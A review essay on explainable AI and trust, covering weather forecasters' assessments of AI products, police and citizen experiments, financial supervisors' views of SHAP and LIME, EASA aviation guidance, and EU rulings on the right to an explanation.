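Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service (NWS) for about an hour and a half each. Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 things they might want to know about a new forecasting product, or be able to do with it, as essential, useful or unnecessary. They rated each one for training and again for daily operations. At least half of them called seven items essential in both settings:

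- comparing the product with observations
- knowing its failure modes, the conditions in which it tends to go wrong
- knowing how well it verifies
- knowing how well it verifies compared with other products
- interacting with it
- checking the input values behind a particular output
- knowing which input variables it uses

The survey also covered attribution. One item was about knowing which information the product treated as most important, for example from a ranking of inputs or an attribution heatmap. Another was about how each input is weighted or affects the outcome. Neither is among the 13 items that Cains and colleagues discuss as essential to at least half of the forecasters in at least one of the two settings, so fewer than half probably considered them essential, though many may still have found them useful. The first item also combined rankings with heatmaps, and a forecaster might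 want a ranking but not a heatmap.

The last two items in the list offer a contrast. Forecasters wanted to know what goes into a product and to interpret the values themselves. One noticed that a product predicted a supercell, a rotating and often dangerous type of storm, behind the leading line of storms, where it seemed out of place. The forecaster wanted to look at the individual inputs, such as the predicted rotation. Cains and colleagues see an opening for explainable AI here. An attribution could indicate which input to look at first, and the forecaster could then check that input against their knowledge of storms. This check would be much easier than making the forecast from scratch.

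The timing of an explanation also matters. All the forecasters considered it essential or useful to know why a product works or fails, but in connection with training. One wanted to learn before the storm season how the probabilities were calculated, and not necessarily to look it up on the day of a severe event. During severe weather, forecasters already have more information than they can read, so they have the least time then for an attribution with every prediction.

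### How the forecasters' ratings changed

In the interview, each forecaster examined one of two experimental products. Nine saw a neural network that predicts what type of storm will form, and seven saw a random forest that predicts severe hail. They first rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 based on a brief description. Then they read six more pieces of information about it, said whether each one changed their trust, and rated the product again.

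The initial ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters refused to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. The table shows how many forecasters said that each piece of information changed their trust. (A few answers are missing.)

| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification results | 14 | 2 | 0 |
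| Modelling technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training data and procedure | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with an existing official forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Results with a different weather model as input (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Verification results raised forecasters' trust, as the survey would suggest, but so did almost everything else they read, including the names of the developers' institutions. No group received poor verification results, so we can't tell from the interviews whether poor results would have lowered the ratings as readily as good ones raised them. The interviewers also belonged to the project that was developing the products, so forecasters may have given higher ratings out of politeness. The increase is good evidence that forecasters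 respond to background information, but weaker evidence that they respond to it appropriately.

Only the results with a different weather model lowered more than one person's trust. The developers had trained the neural network on one weather model's output and then applied it to another's, which two forecasters saw as a reason for caution. Experts should raise this sort of objection, and the forecasters based it on a plain description of how the developers had used the data.

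Agreement with the forecasters' own judgement mattered here too. Those who gave moderate or high initial ratings often said that the product matched their idea of how storms develop. One who gave an 8 for this reason sensibly added, "That's not to say if it didn't mesh it would be wrong." Forecasters can take that attitude more easily than police officers, because they will see from the weather whether they or the product was right.

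Higher ratings still did not mean that forecasters trusted the product enough to use it in operations. One forecaster gave a final rating of 8 but would not fully trust the hail product without personal experience of it. Another wanted to see more events, including a real example with actual radar data. Cains and colleagues describe trust as a process with several phases, in which forecasters first look at a new product, then study its past performance, and then watch it alongside their usual tools during real weather. An explanation could help with the first two phases, but it can't replace watching the product during real weather.

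*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) added 13 interviews about coastal fog to the original 16. None of the 29 forecasters opposed using AI in forecasting, though the researchers acknowledge that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet. Some of the forecasters worried that AI would replace them.

Twelve of the forecasters did not hear the product described as AI until the end of the interview. None of them said that this lowered their opinion of it. Several didn't care how developers had built a product as long as it verified well and helped with difficult forecasts. Others wanted to know more about the training data once they learned that the product was AI. One admitted assuming that a product with machine learning would be "newer, better, shinier" than one without, and suspected that this was the wrong way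 to think. For that forecaster, the risk is too much initial trust, which more explanation might increase.

The fog interviews came closer to testing explanations. According to *NWS Forecaster Perceptions of New AI Guidance for Coastal Fog Prediction* (2024), the forecasters saw explainable-AI analyses of the fog model alongside its verification results and a case study. The paper on all 29 forecasters covers only their general views of AI, so it doesn't show whether those analyses changed anyone's trust.

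Forecasters and developers mean different things by "trustworthy", "explainable" and "interpretable". In *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (2024), a conference abstract with preliminary results, more than 25 forecasters said what the terms meant to them. They talked about their personal experience with a product, its display, and whether they could use it when communicating with colleagues, emergency managers and broadcasters. AI researchers concentrate on performance, technique and technical understanding. A developer who adds a heatmap to make a product "explainable" may therefore not make it explainable in the forecasters' sense.

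### A heatmap in a forecasting display

In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed forecasters at the Korean weather agency attributions for a model that predicts rainfall up to six hours ahead from an hour of radar images. Over about a year of meetings with Korea's meteorological research institute, the developers learned that forecasters wanted to know how well the model does in different types of weather, why it predicts that rain will grow or fade in a certain place, and how certain each prediction is.

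The developers chose integrated gradients to explain why the model made its predictions. They had compared several attribution methods with a deletion test, and performance fell fastest when they removed the inputs that integrated gradients ranked highest. They then asked experts to look at maps for heavy rain in well-understood weather. One map highlighted an area where moist air from two seas meets and rises along a mountain range, which made physical sense. Another was brightest at the edge of the radar's range. The experts considered this an artefact, because the storm was probably moving in from outside the range.

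The final display combined all three kinds of information. Four forecasters compared a version that showed only predictions with two that also showed explanations, and said they trusted the two with explanations more. But when they rated the parts separately, they found the attribution heatmaps hard to understand and did not expect to use them. The increase in trust seems to have come from the information about confidence and about performance in different types of weather.

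Four people are too few to establish much, and all work for one agency. Still, the result fits what the American forecasters said, and the reasons are plausible. Forecasters often have to decide quickly. The model's only input is also radar images, which show where rain is and how it moves, so the heatmap can't show causes such as temperature or moisture. Kim and colleagues conclude that faithfulness isn't enough, and that developers should also measure how complicated an explanation is. That conclusion assumes their maps were faithful, which a deletion test can only partly establish.

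The developers had put considerable work into the confidence display. They adjusted the model's stated confidence to better match how often it was right, and for predictions six hours ahead the average gap between the two fell from 0.320 to 0.003. The forecasters didn't expect to use this display either, because it also took effort to read, so they didn't simply prefer statistics to attributions. They wanted the new system to connect with the ones they already use.

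Attribution proved more useful to the developers. By averaging maps over 75 cases, they estimated that the model uses radar data from up to about 150 kilometres around the place it is predicting. Rain moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so rain that will arrive in three hours or more may lie outside the area the model uses, and predictions that far ahead may be guesses. Consistent with this, the model's score for heavy rain, on a scale where 1 is perfect, falls from 0.604 one hour ahead to 0.126 six hours ahead.

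A weather agency could act on that finding, for example by limiting the model to the next two hours. Verification alone would have revealed the decline, but the attributions also suggest a cause and a possible fix, which is to give the model a wider view. Forecasters could benefit from this without reading heatmaps during a storm.

### The case for explanations in police work

Four members of the innovation lab at Europol, the EU's police agency, argue in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025) that doing without explanations is riskier than using imperfect ones. They expect police forces to use more and more AI output whether or not anyone explains it. Without explanations, people who act on the output may not notice when a model has learned something irrelevant, and people affected by a decision can't challenge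 it properly.

The examples are about finding faults in image classifiers. In one, a heatmap helps to investigate why a model mistook a banana for a handgun. In another, a heatmap reveals that a model recognises pistols by unrelated features, so the developers can improve the training images and retrain it. A detector of faked images might have learned to look at file size and format, because the fakes in its training data happened to differ from the real images in both. It would then fail in an investigation despite doing well in tests.

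Zocholl and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees a full account of how a model works. They show four heatmaps of the same prediction for one image, made with guided backpropagation, a variant of SmoothGrad, occlusion and another perturbation method, and the maps differ considerably. They call such disagreement the major obstacle to using these methods in practice. They also warn that an officer may accept a wrong output because its explanation is impressive, and that people accept explanations more easily when these confirm what they expected.

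The argument is persuasive for developers and specialists who examine a model before a police force adopts it, but much less so for an officer who has to act on one prediction. All the examples concern people with the time and access to investigate, retrain and retest a model. None shows an officer making a better decision because of a heatmap, and the experiments with Dutch officers give little reason to expect that.

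The comparison between imperfect explanations and none also leaves out a third option, which is to give police officers the kind of information that forecasters called essential, such as how often the model is wrong and in which situations. Zocholl and colleagues count documentation about a model's training data, tests and purpose as one of four types of explanation, but note that it doesn't cover individual decisions. In police work, error rates are also hard to measure because nobody knows where unrecorded crimes took place.

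Zocholl and colleagues suggest training officers in how AI works and giving them several partial explanations to combine, so that they don't accept explanations passively. Having to combine explanations resembles using the interfaces that make users commit to a decision before they see the model's. The approach might well reduce over-reliance, but it requires effort that forecasters said they had little time for, so it seems better suited to a forensic examiner with a week for a case than to an officer trying to close off a road.

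### Citizens' trust in explained decisions

Explanations may increase the public's trust more than that of officials. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments with representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. Participants used a mock version of the Dutch police's tool for advising citizens about reporting online fraud. The tool gave them a recommendation about their case, with or without an explanation, and they decided whether to file a report.

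In the first experiment, people read about the procedure behind the recommendation, the reason for it, or both. Every version raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier abstract about the same research, calls the increase in trust major. The second experiment tested explanations of what people could do to get the outcome they wanted. The overall conclusion was that explanations of any form increased trust, perhaps because people appreciate the government's effort to explain itself.

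Selten and colleagues had expected officers to react as citizens had, since most earlier research on public decisions had dealt with citizens. (One such study, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud.) The officers did not. One possible reason is that the experiments with citizens were much larger, so they could detect smaller effects. Another is that officers know the work and can compare the tool's advice with many earlier chases, whereas a citizen who has never reported a fraud has little to compare it with, so even a brief explanation adds something.

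The tasks also differ. A citizen decides about their own report and may use the tool only once, while an officer would use a system repeatedly and answer to a superior for the results. Only Mehrotra and colleagues gave officers and lay people the same task with the same explanations, but their study had only 12 officers, too few to show which of these differences matters.

If people respond to the effort rather than the content, explanations can raise public trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one. Highlighted words chosen at random had a similar effect on people looking for fake hotel reviews. The fraud experiments can't rule this out. Every participant received the same recommendation, so the experiments could show that explanations made people more willing to follow it, but not that people became better at judging when to follow a recommendation.

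The public and an agency's own staff can also differ in whether they trust the same model. A police force might win public confidence by explaining its fraud tool, while its staff ignore the tool because it doesn't fit their work. Or staff might come to rely on a model because it has a good record, even though nobody has explained it to the people it affects. Researchers would therefore learn little about one group's trust by surveying the other.

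## What supervisors, certifiers and courts ask of explanations

Financial supervisors decide whether a bank is managing a model safely, aviation certifiers decide whether an aircraft may carry one, and courts decide whether a company has explained enough to a customer it refused. All three have set out in writing what explanations they expect, but these documents don't show whether an attribution has ever made an authority trust a model.

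### Financial supervisors

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote *Managing explanations* for the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors. They write that a supervisor is unlikely to trust an AI model whose results nobody can understand, but they cite no study of supervisors to support this. Their claim also makes understanding necessary for trust but not sufficient, since a supervisor could understand a model and conclude that it is bad.

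An insurer's model could underprice some risks for years before anyone noticed, and a lender's model could discriminate. A bank may also use a model to calculate its regulatory capital, the minimum it must hold of its own funds against losses, so an error could leave the bank with too little capital.

Regulators define explainability in different ways, and attributions fit some definitions better than others. American agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which SHAP scores arguably show. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. SHAP scores fit this definition less well, because they don't show a model's workings and Shapley values are hard to explain without technical terms.

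Few countries have detailed rules on managing the risks of models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed those of Canada (then a draft), Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, as they stood in September 2025. Most of the rules don't mention explainability, but many are hard to satisfy without it. The table lists some of the requirements and what an attribution could add.

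| Requirement | What an attribution adds |
|---|---|
| Directors understand the model well enough to challenge it | A ranking of features that they can question |
| Documents set out the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations | Very little, since the scores describe outputs and not assumptions |
| People who did not build the model check that it is sound | A lead, if a feature that should not matter scores highly |
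| Staff can question the model when its outputs don't seem to make sense | A list of the inputs to check first |
| The firm monitors whether changed conditions have affected the model | Very little, since this requires comparing predictions with outcomes |

The British rules count a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity, which raises its risk rating. American examiners are also supposed to check that a bank's ratings take explainability into account. Models with higher ratings face stricter requirements, so the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, but it seems reasonable to examine an opaque model that approves mortgages more closely than a simple one that sorts emails.

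The rules differ most on models that a firm buys from a vendor. American rules allow a bank to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's let a bank work with the best information available if it has to. The Emirates' central bank, by contrast, considers a vendor's model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Many British firms don't fully understand the AI they use, so a similar rule in Britain would be very disruptive.

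FINMA, the Swiss regulator, examined models in more depth where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, investors, auditors or the regulator itself. It looked at what drives a model's results, which attributions address, and at how the model behaves under different conditions, which testing addresses.

Some requirements may encourage misleading explanations. Banks that calculate capital with their own models must show that the results are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch regulators pointed out in 2024 that an AI model can produce unintuitive results that are better estimates. A bank with such a model has a reason to choose the explanation that makes the model look most conventional, even if another explanation is more faithful to how the model works.

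### Five weaknesses and a insurance premium

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of SHAP, LIME and similar techniques:

- An explanation may not reflect how the model made its decision.
- A small change to the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- Nobody has a generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
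- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The last weakness is especially serious for a supervisor, because the bank under examination usually chooses the model, the attribution method and the baseline. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, argue that post hoc explanations fail when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. Without falsifying anything, a bank can run several methods and submit the explanation least likely to prompt questions.

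The International Association of Insurance Supervisors takes these limits into account in its July 2025 advice. Supervisors could require insurers that use a complex model to apply tools such as Shapley values or LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools have limitations, insurers could consider a simpler model instead. Where they can't reach the desired level of explainability, they should add safeguards such as stricter data management and human oversight. Since all these tools have limitations, insurers who followed the advice literally would consider a simpler model nearly every time.

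The association also gives an example of how an insurer could use SHAP to explain a premium to a customer. The customer learns that driving history had a "40% impact", vehicle type 30 percent and location 20 percent. But SHAP scores are amounts above or below an average, and they can be negative. Take two customers who both pay $200 more than the average:

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
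| Driving history | +$80 | +$200 |
| Vehicle type | +$60 | −$150 |
| Location | +$40 | +$100 |
| Everything else | +$20 | +$50 |
| **Difference from the average premium** | **+$200** | **+$200** |

If the insurer ignores the signs of the scores when it calculates the percentages, both customers get the same explanation. Customer B would not learn that their car lowered the premium by $150, and might sell it to save money.

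Supervisors can misread these methods too. In a footnote, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe LIME as changing risk factors slightly and giving higher weights to the factors whose altered values produce outputs closer to the original. On that description, a factor that made no difference at all would get the highest weight. LIME's weights in fact apply to the altered inputs, not to the factors. The slip supports one of the paper's own conclusions, that authorities need to train their staff to understand the explanations firms submit. (The Bank for International Settlements also has a project, called Noor, to develop tools with which supervisors can examine firms' models themselves.)

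### Exceptions for models that perform well

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that rules could require models that are explainable by design for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explanations of opaque ones. They think a single technique may not be enough for a complex model, so a firm might have to use several. That would make it harder for the firm to submit only the most flattering explanation. But the supervisor would need a way to choose between explanations that disagree. Most of the data scientists and researchers whom Krishna and colleagues surveyed had no good way to do this.

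Their boldest proposal is to let firms use some models that don't fully meet the standard. The model's performance would have to be clearly and significantly better than that of simpler ones, and the gap in explainability would have to be small. The firm would also need safeguards:

- frequent tests, including by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
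- stronger data management and human oversight
- a "circuit breaker" that stops the model automatically in extreme conditions
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it proves faulty

For regulatory capital, they suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter output floor. A floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. If the standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 80 percent, the bank must hold at least $80 million, even if its model produces a figure of $50 million. The floor limits the damage from a bad model without anyone having to understand the model.

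Most of these safeguards concern how a model behaves, not why. Even if they are good enough for the models that are hardest to explain, a bank may still need attributions for the rest, because attributions are available on the first day and behaviour in lending takes a long time to observe. A mortgage may default years after the decision, and the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

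Language models make the requirement harder to meet. Singapore's financial regulator found a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a model's written account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, even if it sounds appealing. They think this may limit such models to low-risk activities.

### Two kinds of explanation in aviation

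The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, tells companies what the agency is likely to expect of machine-learning systems, but it is not yet binding. Level 1 systems assist people who make the decisions themselves, for example by suggesting the best airport for a diversion. Level 2 systems can also decide and act, while a person oversees them and can override them.

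EASA's guidance separates explanations by audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators want a detailed account of how a system works. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need to understand a particular result well enough to act on it, which EASA calls operational explainability.

For engineers and certifiers, a company must document explanation methods that help link inputs to outputs and detect bias or unintended behaviour. EASA gives saliency maps and local approximation, the idea behind LIME, as illustrative examples for convolutional networks. But only one of the nine objectives for this kind of explainability calls for explanation methods. Two cover who needs explanations and why, and the other six cover confidence, monitoring and recording. For example, the system must indicate the level of confidence in an output and check that its inputs fall within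 the conditions for which it was designed.

These six are arguably more useful than a heatmap for appropriate trust. An attribution shows which parts of a camera image influenced a landing system, but a warning that the image is unlike anything in the system's intended conditions lets the crew know when to doubt the system.

EASA also requires companies to begin with what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence that the training data were suitable and that the model works reliably on new data. EASA considers explainability impractical without this evidence. This reverses the usual argument that explanation comes first and trust follows, but it makes sense because an unreliable system is unsafe to fly even if its explanations are clear.

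The system's inputs and outputs must also survive an accident, in crash-protected memory if the system is on board. With these records and the original model, investigators could rerun the model and try several attribution methods without the time pressure a pilot faces.

### What a pilot needs from an explanation

For operational explainability, EASA asks for explanations that are clear, relevant, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. Attributions meet some of these requirements more easily than others.

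An explanation is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether a decision is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the context of its training, the weight it gave each factor, the circumstances it considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. An attribution supplies the weights, but a pilot who sees that weather counted heavily against one airport still doesn't know whether the system used the latest report, or whether its goal was to save time or fuel.

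The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the situation. A pilot in an emergency needs something short, while an inexperienced one with time to spare may want more. Attributions are easy to shorten, since software can show only the top two or three features. EASA also suggests considering how much users trust the system, since those who trust it may accept less detail. That seems risky, because the people most likely to over-rely on the system would then get the least information to check it with.

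The right time for an explanation depends on what the system is about to do. The crew should know beforehand if it is going to lower the landing gear, because that changes how the aircraft flies. In other urgent situations, an explanation may only help afterwards. Training is also a form of explanation, because pilots who have learned how a system works can interpret its behaviour themselves. The American weather forecasters also preferred to learn in advance how a system works.

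Validity is the requirement closest to faithfulness, and the least developed. The company "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation", but the guidance proposes no way to show this, though it does for most of the other requirements. Researchers haven't agreed on a test either.

EASA treats explanations as one of several influences on trust, along with the user's experience, the maturity of the system and whether its decisions are predictable. It also notes that an explanation reporting a malfunction will not increase trust.

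### Aviation rules in progress

EASA is turning these expectations into rules. Its plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the rules on the 2024 guidance. The agency published a first proposal on 10 November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public could comment until March 2026 and that, as of September, the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

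EASA (2026) released draft guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. It covers Level 3 systems, where the person responsible may be far away or absent. At the most autonomous level there is no user to receive an explanation, so only engineers, certifiers and investigators would need one. The first approvals will probably be for more modest systems. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names alerts for possible runway overruns, followed by traffic detection.

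In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions a regulator could ask a company. They cover what the system is for, how it could cause harm, how the company chose its data, how it tested the model in unusual conditions and how it will notice a decline in performance. Explanations come up once, in a question about the human role that also mentions alerts, override and training. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

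It also sensibly suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Similarly, heatmaps helped most where users could easily check the answer.

### European courts and the right to an explanation

A loan applicant rejected by a model has a narrower question than a certifier and usually has no access to the model. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. A company can't avoid these rules just by leaving the last step to somebody else. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* describes an EU Court of Justice ruling that a credit score can itself be a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it.

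The same court considered what the explanation must contain in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be sufficient.

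An explanation of what was "actually applied" must in effect be faithful to the model, but much of the evidence that would prove its faithfulness would not be "intelligible". The court suggested meeting both requirements by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, whereas SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction.

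Suppose a credit check computes

score = 50 + 2 × (years at current address) − 10 × (missed payments),

and requires at least 40 points. An applicant with one year and three missed payments gets 22. The average applicant has six years and one missed payment, and gets 52. SHAP divides the gap of −30 into −20 for the missed payments and −10 for the address. The applicant might conclude that a longer stay would help, but even the average of six years would bring the score only to 32. With one missed payment instead of three, it would have been 42, enough to pass. The second statement is what the court had in mind, and the applicant can check it against their own records.

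For a formula this simple, anyone can work out one answer from the other. For a complicated model, the SHAP scores don't show which change would have reversed the decision, so the company has to run the model on altered data. But a counterfactual may leave out other principles that the company applied.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right. Officials may therefore see more than the customer, but they will need the expertise to understand it.

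### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement, and applies when a decision that relies on one of them has legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

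An attribution can help explain the main elements of a decision, but not the system's role in it. If an official reads a risk score and then refuses a benefit, SHAP can divide the score among the model's inputs, but it can't show whether the official followed the score automatically, weighed it against an interview, or had already decided. A record of the official's judgement before and after seeing the score would be better evidence of the system's role.

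It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. For AI built into products already covered by safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed Section 1. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. Until a court or the legislators settle this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

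Neither law requires SHAP, LIME or any other particular method. Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, also advises organisations to consider the audience. Its *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes staff who use a system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors, and notes that each may need a different level of detail. A single chart is therefore unlikely to suit any of them.

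### Should authorities require attributions?

The case for requiring attributions is strongest for tabular data, such as loan applications. The columns have names, the attribution scores take little computation, and a supervisor can read through a list of 30 columns and notice one that should not be there. A direct test can reveal only a problem that somebody has thought to test for. The requirement also makes a bank examine its own model, which it might otherwise not do until something went wrong.

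When a supervisor already suspects something specific, though, a test is usually better than an attribution score. To find out whether a lender's model uses the applicant's district, the supervisor could have the lender change the district in 10,000 past applications, leave everything else as it was, and count how many decisions change. If 300 do, the result is easy to understand. The test would miss a model that infers the district from other columns, but so might a SHAP score for the district.

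In aviation, testing can't easily rule out rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that a landing system fails no more than once in n landings, certifiers need about 3n landings without a failure, or three million for a rate of one in a million. They therefore have good reason to want insight into a model as well as test results. But saliency maps don't solve this problem, because each one covers a single image, and the dangerous image may be one that nobody has tried. They are also poor at revealing cues that an inspector doesn't already suspect.

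Monitoring works well for rainfall forecasts but badly for mortgage lending. It can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but only after they have begun to do harm.

A simpler model avoids many of these problems, because a supervisor can read it directly. A 2023 report by Canada's banking regulator and the Global Risk Institute argued that simple models aren't always less accurate than complex ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest making developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of conditions. A supervisor can then decide whether the improvement, such as two fewer defaults in every thousand loans, justifies using a model that is harder to understand, as it may well for some uses.

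A rule that only requires "an explainability tool such as SHAP" is the weakest of these options, since a firm can comply by attaching a chart. An authority that wants attributions should first state the question it needs answered. It should also specify the baseline and how the software fills in missing features, and require the firm to report how much the ranking of features changes when it repeats the calculation.
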